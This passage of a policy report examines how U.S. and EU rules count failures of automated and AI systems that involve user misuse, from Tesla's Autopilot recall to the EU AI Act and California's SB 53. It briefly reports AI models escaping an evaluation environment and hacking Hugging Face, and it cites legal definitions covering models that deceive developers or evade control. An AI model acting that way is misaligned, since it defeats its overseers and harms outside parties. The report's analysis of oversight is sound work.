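This is weaker evidence on whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Inattentive people also crash cars that have no automation, and NHTSA conceded that gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain. The agency relied on the circumstances of the crashes rather than a simple comparison of crash rates. Finding a defect under the Wheels rule does not require proof that people would be safer without the product.

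### The recall and the doubts about it

Tesla filed recall 23V-838, covering 2,031,220 cars, in December 2023, before the investigation closed. Its official subject is "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse", which implies that product failure and misuse can occur together. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver. According to Teslarati, the update could suspend a driver's use of the automatic steering after repeated inattention.

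NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the remedy on the day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the update. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. NHTSA also planned to consider why Tesla had left some apparently related updates out of the recall. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion.

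NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the number of repaired cars at 2,007,492, or nearly 99%. This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it measures how many cars received the software. It doesn't show whether their drivers now watch the road, and neither do twenty crashes with no figure for miles driven.

### Benavides v. Tesla

One crash from the same period led to a large verdict. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

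In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, which left most of the fault with McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

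Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Several groups filed briefs for Tesla on July 9, 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The Chamber's brief opposes a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. On the figures above, the reduced punitive award would be about $128 million.

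The Foundation's point about blame gives some reason to punish a company less, because it may deserve less punishment when somebody else did most of the harm. It is a much weaker reason to leave the crash out of a count of Autopilot failures. NHTSA had to ask whether the same thing kept happening, and McGee's crash would be part of that pattern whether the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility or 3%.

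### How many seconds before the crash?

Drivers often take over from an automated system just before a crash, or switch it off by accident. Anyone counting the system's crashes therefore needs to set a window of time before impact, and count a crash if the system was active at any point in that window.

NHTSA's standing order on crash reports, last amended effective June 16, 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For driver assistance systems, these are crashes in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is hit, or an airbag goes off.

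Tesla uses a five-second window before impact in its own statistics. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* quotes Tesla's explanation that drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*, Tesla applied the same window to Autopilot in 2021 and said this kept its statistics conservative. The window is more conservative than counting only the crashes in which the system was still on at impact.

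Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles with its automation on. In 70 serious crashes, the system was active during the last five seconds before impact. In another 20, the driver had switched it off between five and 30 seconds before impact. A five-second window gives 0.7 serious crashes per million miles, while a 30-second window gives 0.9 for the same cars and drivers.

Neither window is obviously wrong. A driver who has been steering by hand for 25 seconds and then hits a deer probably cannot blame the automation. But a driver who takes over in confusion, on a bend the system was handling badly, may crash more than five seconds later. NHTSA wants leads for its investigators, who can discard an irrelevant report after reading it. A published crash rate gets no such review, so every irrelevant crash it includes makes the company's product look worse. Comparing numbers that use different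 windows can be misleading.

In NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, 43 of the 55 accidental-override crashes studied in detail happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. A five-second window would include those 43 but might leave out the other 12.

Crash severity probably matters more. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to police. It also found Autopilot crashes for which the car had sent Tesla no report. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison with the national average depends on assumptions about unreported crashes, which could make that average too high or too low.

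Tesla rightly counts crashes regardless of who is to blame, while many AI developers do not count failures this way. Koopman approves of this practice, though he criticises Tesla's comparison with other vehicles. A fatal crash in Texas shows why the practice is useful. A Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal crash investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. The driver may turn out to be almost entirely responsible, but if Autopilot was active within the counting window, the crash should still be counted, with the explanation reported alongside it.

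### Use error in medical devices

Device makers had their own version of the Wheels argument. For years, setting an infusion pump to ten times the right rate counted as a "user error", which implied that the hospital should retrain the nurse. Usability specialists objected that people repeatedly make the same mistakes with the same designs. If a pump displays 5.0 in a way that looks like 50, the next nurse will probably misread it too. The specialists came to prefer the more neutral term "use error".

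IEC 62366-1, the international standard on designing medical devices that people can use safely, applies the term "use error" when the result of using a device differs from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A use error can therefore happen while somebody is following the instructions. The standard does not count an unexpected result as a use error if a device malfunction caused it.

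Abnormal use is a much smaller category. It covers only conscious, intentional violations of normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably address through the design of the user interface. Examples include sabotage and deliberately disregarding safety information. Breaking the instructions by mistake does not count. Even for abnormal use, the manufacturer has to consider protections outside the interface, such as a physical limit on the dose.

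The second condition is the important one because it stops a manufacturer from dismissing an act just because it was deliberate. Suppose nurses regularly silence an alarm that goes off every few minutes for no reason. They do it deliberately, and the manual may forbid it, but a better alarm would largely solve the problem. The manufacturer could not properly call this abnormal use until it had improved the alarm.

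American reporting rules still use the older phrase "user error", but they count events it causes as reportable. Manufacturers must report to the FDA, normally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The definition of "caused or contributed" in 21 CFR 803.3 covers events resulting from user error, as well as malfunction, poor design and bad labeling. A manufacturer must therefore report a death even if it is sure that a nurse using the device was at fault. Under another provision, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the company caused the harm.

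The resulting database is incomplete, partly because patients have no duty to report. The FDA warns that the reports cannot be used to establish how often an event happens, because nobody knows how many events went unreported or how often people used the device. The database is useful for noticing that a certain pump keeps producing tenfold overdoses, but it is a poor basis for ranking pumps by safety.

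### When does a chatbot become a medical device?

These duties apply only to devices, and a product is a device only if its intended use is medical, which in American law roughly means diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. If a chatbot's intended use falls outside that definition, its developer has no duty under the FDA's device rules to report the paracetamol overdose, as a use error or as anything else.

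The FDA may infer intended use from more than the label, so a disclaimer alone does not determine it. 21 CFR 801.4 has an exception for firms that merely know about a new use, but a chatbot's developer cannot easily rely on it. The exception covers authorized or exempt devices that health care providers use or prescribe, so it does not fit a chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed and whose users are patients.

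The FDA could weigh OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health against everything else on the launch page. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt by statute, but an answer about what dose to give a sick child goes beyond that. Congress also exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it serves health professionals who can review the basis for its recommendations, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

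The FDA's policy on software excludes electronic medical textbooks and general-purpose tools not sold for medical use, such as a phone app that works as a magnifying glass. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a chatbot explaining a blood test is closer to a textbook than to a blood analyser, and that a rule covering every source of health information would also cover search engines. The argument is more convincing for an ordinary chatbot than for a product with "Health" in its name, and it weakens as the answers become more specific to one patient.

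The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software and on wellness products in January 2026, but it does not appear to have set a specific rule for general-purpose chatbots. As of early December 2026, it is not known to have authorized such a chatbot as a medical device or taken enforcement action against one for giving medical advice.

### What carries over to chatbots

A pickup truck has one main use, carrying things along a road, and a medical device usually has a narrow approved purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot has neither. GM said it had designed its wheel for a reasonable overload of 15 percent. Engineers could argue over whether that was enough, but no one can define an equivalent overload for a chatbot.

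The Wheels opinion suggests a way round this. In a footnote, Leventhal observed that the same part might be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because people drive them differently. By the same reasoning, questions about medicines and help with spreadsheets could be separate classes of use, each with its own expected range of behaviour and its own failures. The developer can learn that range from its logs far more easily than GM could learn what its customers were hauling.

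The burden of proof also transfers well to AI, for the same reason. A developer that wants to exclude a harm from the count because the use was extraordinary can check its users' conversations to show how rare such use is. An injured user can't show how common it is, because they can see only their own conversation.

Tesla required drivers to supervise Autopilot and had a system that checked whether they were doing so, though NHTSA found that system too weak. A chatbot developer that requires users to check every answer generally has no way of knowing whether anyone does. An agency that applied NHTSA's reasoning would ask what the product does to encourage checking, and would give little weight to a sentence in the terms that requires it.

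The distinction between use error and abnormal use works for the parent with the syrup, who trusted an answer and did not knowingly defy anything. It is harder to apply to somebody who tricks a chatbot into helping with a fraud. That person clearly meets the first condition for abnormal use, but the second depends on whether the developer could reasonably have stopped the trick, and that changes as safeguards improve. The device standard also assumes that most users want the device to work as intended, whereas some users want a chatbot to do harm and are good at getting it to.

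A broken wheel is also easier to find than a bad answer. The owner knows it broke, and an engineer can examine the metal. A person may act on wrong advice weeks after receiving it and never connect the harm to the advice. With delays that long, a window measured in seconds would be useless. Even a 30-day window would miss someone whose liver failed slowly, and it would count many people who asked about a headache and later fell ill for unrelated reasons.

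## Can a provider escape the EU AI Act's high-risk rules by forbidding a use?

A provider can probably keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses, but only if it excludes them consistently in everything it publishes. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promoted the banned use. This position comes from draft European Commission guidelines, and no court is known to have tested it.

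The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. Under the classification rule in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, policing and employment. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

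Sorting systems by use requires some way of establishing what the use is. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, contains the two relevant definitions:

- **Intended purpose**, in Article 3(12), is the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.
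- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse**, in Article 3(13), is use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

The provider writes every document that Article 3(12) lists, so it strongly influences which rules apply to it. American device regulators may also consider how a seller distributes a product and what the seller knows about its actual use, neither of which Article 3(12) mentions. The article does include advertising, so a provider cannot rely on its most cautious document alone.

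Once a system is high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The instructions for use must describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including such misuse, that may lead to those risks (Article 13), and human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise them (Article 14). For example, the provider of a product for ranking job applicants might have to consider that employers will also use it to choose whom to dismiss, even if the manual forbids this. Under the Act's preamble, however, providers need not give a system additional training specifically to deal with foreseeable misuse.

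These articles apply only to high-risk systems. A provider that keeps its system out of that class therefore has no duty under Article 9 to study how people misuse it, however foreseeable the misuse is.

### What counts as an exclusion

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 19, 2026) address this question in three paragraphs. Paragraph 10 repeats that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Taken alone, that would let a provider forbid every use listed in Annex III and treat any customer who ignored the ban as misusing the system.

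Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and intended use unambiguously. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose is deemed to include those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Merely stating that high-risk uses are excluded does not help if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials.

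These paragraphs are consistent, though they seem to conflict, because the effect of foreseeable use depends on how well the provider has excluded it. If the provider has not excluded CV screening, foreseeable use for screening helps to bring it within the intended purpose, but if the provider has excluded it properly, the same use counts as misuse and stays outside that purpose. The number of customers who actually screen CVs with the product does not affect the result.

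Some existing clauses would probably fail this test. Microsoft's description of Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" conflicted with the rest of its marketing, and the company disowned it. OpenAI's clause is different because it allows high-stakes automated actions, including in employment, if a human reviews them, rather than excluding them. Human review might not keep a hiring tool out of the high-risk class either. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final choice.

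### Does this catch every general-purpose system?

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, unless the provider has taken clear and coherent steps to exclude those purposes in all relevant documents. It warns that this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern.

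This objection reflects a practical worry. A provider of a CV-ranking product can study how it treats applicants with career breaks or foreign degrees, but if a general assistant counted as high-risk for everything in Annex III, its provider would have to do similar work for exam marking, credit scoring, asylum claims and much else. Few firms could do this well. Most would probably publish a long list of exclusions instead, and customers who had been openly using the assistant for these tasks might continue without mentioning it.

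The reply is that a provider can avoid the presumption by not selling the product for these uses. DLA Piper's own description of the market supports this reply, because a firm that advertises to recruiters and takes their money can reasonably be expected to follow the rules on recruitment software. The requirement to be consistent across "all materials" is harder to defend if authorities apply it strictly. A large company has thousands of web pages and many resellers, and a single careless sales presentation should not decide how the law treats a product that hundreds of millions of people use. An authority could instead judge the general impression the materials give, as the words "overall presentation" suggest.

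A critic could also object that paragraph 12 is too lenient, because the provider only has to describe limits, not enforce them. A provider could exclude CV screening on every page it publishes and still offer an assistant that ranks any stack of CVs on request. Even if its logs showed a million such requests a month, nothing in paragraph 12 would expressly require it to reconsider the classification. An authority might argue that what the assistant does on request is part of how the provider presents it, but the draft does not settle this. Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the assessment itself, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities.

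The Commission missed the February 2, 2026 deadline that Article 6 set for the guidelines. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, it extended its consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year. None is known to have appeared by early December. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it.

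### An employer screens CVs anyway

In another invented case, a firm's terms forbid customers to use its general AI assistant to screen job applicants. A logistics company gets 400 applications for five supervisor jobs. Its recruiter uploads the CVs, asks the assistant for a ranking and rejects the bottom 300. The assistant marked people down for gaps in employment, and most of them are women who took time off to raise children. For simplicity, the high-risk rules already apply in full in this example.

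If the provider's website has a page for recruiters that offers to "shortlist candidates in minutes", the ban in the terms has no effect under paragraph 12, and the assistant is high-risk. Its provider should have assessed the risk of discrimination before selling it. The logistics company is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. It may also have broken its contract, but that does not change the classification.

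If the provider has excluded CV screening in its terms, manual and sales materials, and publishes no recruitment examples, the assistant is not high-risk, at least on account of recruitment. Using it to screen CVs is foreseeable misuse in the ordinary sense, and very probably under Article 3(13), but the provider has no duty under Article 9 to assess that misuse.

Responsibility can then shift to the employer. Under the amended supply-chain rule in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a system's provider if it modifies the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The logistics company would take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It would find this very hard because it did not build the assistant and knows little about how it works.

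The original provider normally has to help. The 2026 amendments specify that it must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Breaching these duties is punishable by a fine. But the duties don't apply if the original provider has made it clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion therefore keeps the assistant out of the high-risk class and also relieves the provider of any duty to tell the employer what goes wrong when the assistant ranks people.

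This is defensible in the case of an employer. The logistics company decided to automate its hiring, could have bought a product made for that purpose, and had professional staff who could read the terms. A provider should not have to support every business that ignores its instructions. If the new provider cannot meet its duties, the lawful course is to stop using the assistant for hiring, which is what the terms required.

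The arrangement works less well if the employer doesn't know that it has become a provider. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chat window may not think she has changed the assistant's purpose, and it is uncertain whether she has. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose by the original provider's documents, which the employer has not altered. The employer could argue that it only misused the assistant, which would leave nobody with a provider's duties. DLA Piper reads the draft guidelines as confirming that the regulatory burden falls on whoever determines and directs the high-risk use. That reading fits the aim of Article 25 better, since someone who builds a hiring process around the assistant has in practice given it a new purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may resolve the question.

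The employer might also try an exemption in Article 6. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that only converts 400 CVs into a common layout could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants almost certainly would not. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate somebody's likely performance at work.

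Article 25 is of little use when a private individual ignores the terms. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, so no one would expect the parent with the paracetamol syrup to complete a conformity assessment.

### Which incidents must a provider report?

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider normally has at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days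 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. (Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty.)

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* on September 26, 2025. Its stated aims include an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns, which is a reason to report failures regardless of who was at fault. The draft would require deployers that identify a serious incident to tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider did not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take on the provider's reporting duties.

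The draft would probably cover the rejected applicants, since its examples of indirect harm include a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. However, it limits fundamental rights reports to infringements that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale", a threshold that does not appear in the Act's definition. It is unclear whether 300 rejections by one employer would meet that threshold. If the same assistant rejected applicants this way at a thousand employers, each employer might decide that its own case was too small to report.

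### Paragraph 14

The draft is least clear about users' mistakes. Paragraph 14 limits reportable harm to cases where the system is used "in accordance with its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse". The same sentence excludes incidents due to "the wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The draft therefore covers foreseeable misuse but apparently excludes wrong use, although all misuse is wrong in some sense.

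The wording is loose even before the exclusion. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so no single use can fit both, and "and" must mean "or".

The two halves of the sentence are consistent if "wrong, unexpected use" means use that is both wrong and unexpected. The logistics company's screening was wrong, but any provider of a general assistant would expect it, so the exclusion would not apply. On this reading, the exclusion only confirms that a provider need not report harm from misuse that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

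Other parts of the draft support this reading. Paragraph 10 defines a malfunction to include a failure to perform as the technical documentation states, for the intended purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. One of the reportable examples in paragraph 13 is a system that analyses a medical image incorrectly, after which a physician relies on the analysis and harms the patient. This incident is reportable even though the physician could have looked at the image more carefully, so a user's mistake does not always make an incident unreportable.

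Still, a provider that wanted to report less could find support in the text. "Reasonably foreseeable" is an objective standard, whereas "unexpected" can be read as depending on what the provider says it expected. The draft also mentions "unexpected errors" separately from unexpected use. A provider could accept that physicians would rely on its system and still call this physician's failure to check the image an unexpected error. Some physicians will predictably miss tumours, and an authority looking for patterns needs those cases, even if the provider is right in the sense that nobody can predict which physician will miss which tumour.

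The words "due to" are also unclear when an incident has several causes. Under paragraph 13, a malfunction is causal if the harm would not have occurred without it. Both the assistant's biased ranking and the recruiter's decision to use it were necessary for the discrimination in the logistics company's hiring. The draft does not specify whether the exclusion applies in such a case. If it applies whenever the user's error is one of the causes, it could remove a large share of the incidents that the rest of the draft makes reportable.

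The Commission could fix this by excluding only harm caused solely by use that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It could also borrow from the EU's definition of a medical-device incident, which expressly includes "use-error due to ergonomic features". The draft quotes this definition in a footnote, but paragraph 14 has no equivalent. A clearer rule would lead to more reports, including some of incidents for which users were almost entirely to blame. The draft raises a concern about reports that require no action from the authorities, but the Act already limits the duty to serious incidents, so users' errors do not have to be excluded for that reason.

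The guidance was due by August 2, 2025. The consultation on the draft closed on November 7, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026. No final version was known as of early December 2026, so the wording of paragraph 14 may still change.

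### One filter after another

Paragraph 14 covers an incident only if the system involved is high-risk, and that classification depends on the intended purpose alone. The provider of a system outside the high-risk class does not have to file an Article 73 report, however serious the harm or foreseeable the misuse. Paragraph 14's inclusion of foreseeable misuse therefore helps mainly with specialised products, such as a hiring tool that somebody uses to decide on dismissals. It does not cover a general assistant used for hiring if the provider has properly excluded that use.

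For the logistics company, the result depends on the provider's marketing and on how authorities read Article 25.

| Situation | Is there a high-risk system? | Who has the provider's duties? | Who reports a serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The terms forbid CV screening, but the website promotes it | Yes, the assistant | The assistant's provider | The assistant's provider |
| All materials exclude it, and the employer has changed the purpose | Yes, the assistant as the employer uses it | The employer | The employer |
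| All materials exclude it, and mere use does not change the purpose | No | Nobody | Nobody |

In the table's second row, the employer has the duty to report, but it would first have to recognise that it had become a provider and discover that the ranking was biased. It would then be reporting its own discrimination to an authority. The company that could detect the same bias across thousands of customers would have no duty under Article 73 to look for it. Rejected applicants could still bring claims under discrimination law, but most would never learn how they were ranked.

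The parent's case would also fail at classification. The child's two nights in hospital would count as serious harm under the draft guidance, which lists conditions that require hospitalisation. But Annex III does not cover health advice to the public, so the chatbot would be high-risk only if it were a regulated product such as a medical device. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and physical injuries fall under the device rules. If a disclaimer kept the chatbot from being a device, the overdose would not have to be reported under either set of rules.

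### The postponed dates

Almost none of this has practical effect yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The classification rules and the main duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including recruitment tools, and from August 2, 2028 to regulated products and their safety components.

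The EU gave the lack of technical standards as a reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

Article 73, which requires providers to report incidents involving high-risk systems, has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because it belongs to a chapter that the amendments did not postpone. The rule that determines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply yet, though, so the reporting duty appears to cover no systems for now.

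Even after the new dates, the high-risk rules will generally cover a system that was already on the market only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could remain exempt for years if its provider made no significant design changes. A general assistant would probably lose the exemption sooner because developers keep replacing the underlying models, but providers and authorities may disagree about which updates are significant design changes.

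### A ban that does not depend on intended purpose

The same amendments contain a rule that a provider cannot avoid through its documents. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers any system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Authorities must consider foreseeable misuse when judging those safeguards.

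The European Union lists usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, along with refusal training, filters and abuse detection, so forbidding a use can help a provider comply. But the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, taking account of foreseeable attempts to get around them. Elon Musk's warning to Grok users in January 2026 would not have met that standard while Grok was still producing the images.

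Legislators could apply a similar test to high-risk classification, classing a general assistant as high-risk for recruitment if it reliably ranks CVs on request and its provider has done nothing effective to stop this. The comparison is limited because nobody has a legitimate reason to make sexual images of a person without consent, whereas ranking job applicants is lawful if the employer follows the rules, and an assistant can't easily distinguish an employer's request from a student's exercise. A foreseeability test would also cover nearly every capable assistant, which industry already fears from paragraph 12. It would at least give providers a reason to find out how many employers ignore the ban.

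## Do frontier AI laws and public databases count misuse?

Frontier AI laws and public databases both count misuse, in that neither excludes an event because a user broke the developer's terms. Frontier AI laws apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are about disasters, so they leave out most harm to individuals, but the EU's duty can cover a single death. Public databases have the broadest definitions but mostly contain events journalists have covered.

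### What the three states count

California's law, *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four things:

- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
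- death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- death or injury from "loss of control" of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

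New York largely copied these definitions into its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois did the same in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

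None of the definitions has an exception for users who break the developer's terms. SB 53's opening findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". If a terrorist tricked a model into giving expert-level help with a nerve agent that killed 60 people, the developer would have to report the incident. The developer would have difficulty arguing that the risk was unforeseeable, because its own usage policy banned weapons development.

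These laws therefore seem to filter events by the scale and kind of harm, regardless of whether the use was allowed. Some hypothetical events show how accurate that reading is.

| Invented event | Reportable in the three states? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A nerve agent made with a model's expert-level help kills 60 people | Yes | Listed kind of harm, above the threshold |
| An arsonist plans a fire with a chatbot's help, and 60 people die | Probably not | A person set the fire, and no listed weapon was involved |
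| An unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion | Yes | Listed kind of harm, above the threshold |
| A thief steals $1.2 billion with an agent, approving every step | Probably not | The agent had human supervision |
| A chatbot gives 5,000 people a wrong dose, and all of them die separately | No | Wrong doses are not listed, and each death is a separate incident |
| A developer loses control of a model, which injures one person | Yes | Loss of control has no minimum number of victims |

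The reading is mostly right, but it needs two corrections. Scale does not always matter, since one injury is enough after a loss of control or a theft of model weights, and the deception category requires no injury. The laws also leave out some very large misuse. A developer would have to report a theft that its agent committed alone, but the same theft, with the same loss, probably falls outside the definition if a customer was closely involved in using the agent to commit it, so the developer would not have to report it.

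The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that a model gives out if that information is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI foundation model. This is reasonable, because we don't expect a library to report a poisoner who read its chemistry books. But after an attack, someone has to compare what the model wrote with what was already public, and the developer does this first.

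The fifth row of the table matters most for ordinary users. Harm from everyday chatbot use tends to reach people separately, and the words "single incident" mean that these harms can't be added together to count as a catastrophe.

There is a good case for requiring reports only for a short list of grave events. California sends these reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters. If developers had to report every overdose or suicide that followed a conversation with a chatbot, the office would receive a great deal of private medical information that it has no particular skill in assessing. A short list is also easier to enforce. The drawback is that individual injuries depend on lawsuits, other regulators and the press to come to light.

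### Who decides, and how fast

The developer makes the first decision in all three states, although members of the public can also file reports. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the second starting point. All three states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

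Under the reasonable-belief standard, a developer that knows a model helped with a deadly attack has three days to report it and cannot wait to determine whether the attacker or the safeguard was more at fault. New York's law deals with fault separately and does not prevent a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. The developer can report the attack and still blame the attacker in court, much as a device maker can file a report with the FDA without admitting that its device caused the injury.

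The same laws also require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and a system card can serve as the report. But the definition of a reportable incident does not refer to those uses. Legislators could easily have limited incidents to harm within the intended uses, and they were right not to, because that would have let each developer write its own exemption.

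The report form in each state contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It has no item for a user's breach or a failed safeguard, and a developer may mention both or neither in its statement. An official could therefore count the incidents that began with a jailbreak only if developers had mentioned it.

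Outsiders will see even less, because the incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The states will instead publish anonymised summaries, annually from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York, and by January 2029 in Illinois. In New York and Illinois, all frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

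### The hack that California's law missed

The first prominent test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved no misuse by a customer. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, thinks the omission was a mistake.

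A company's own models had broken into another company, which most people would call a serious safety incident. But the hack is not known to have injured anyone or done anything close to $1 billion of damage, so under the statute's definitions it fell below the threshold, as any minor event would.

Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that OpenAI asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". California released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight on November 18, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lower thresholds would bring in more hacks, but the child's overdose would be counted only if legislators also added ordinary injuries from wrong answers to the kinds of harm that count.

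### The European duty

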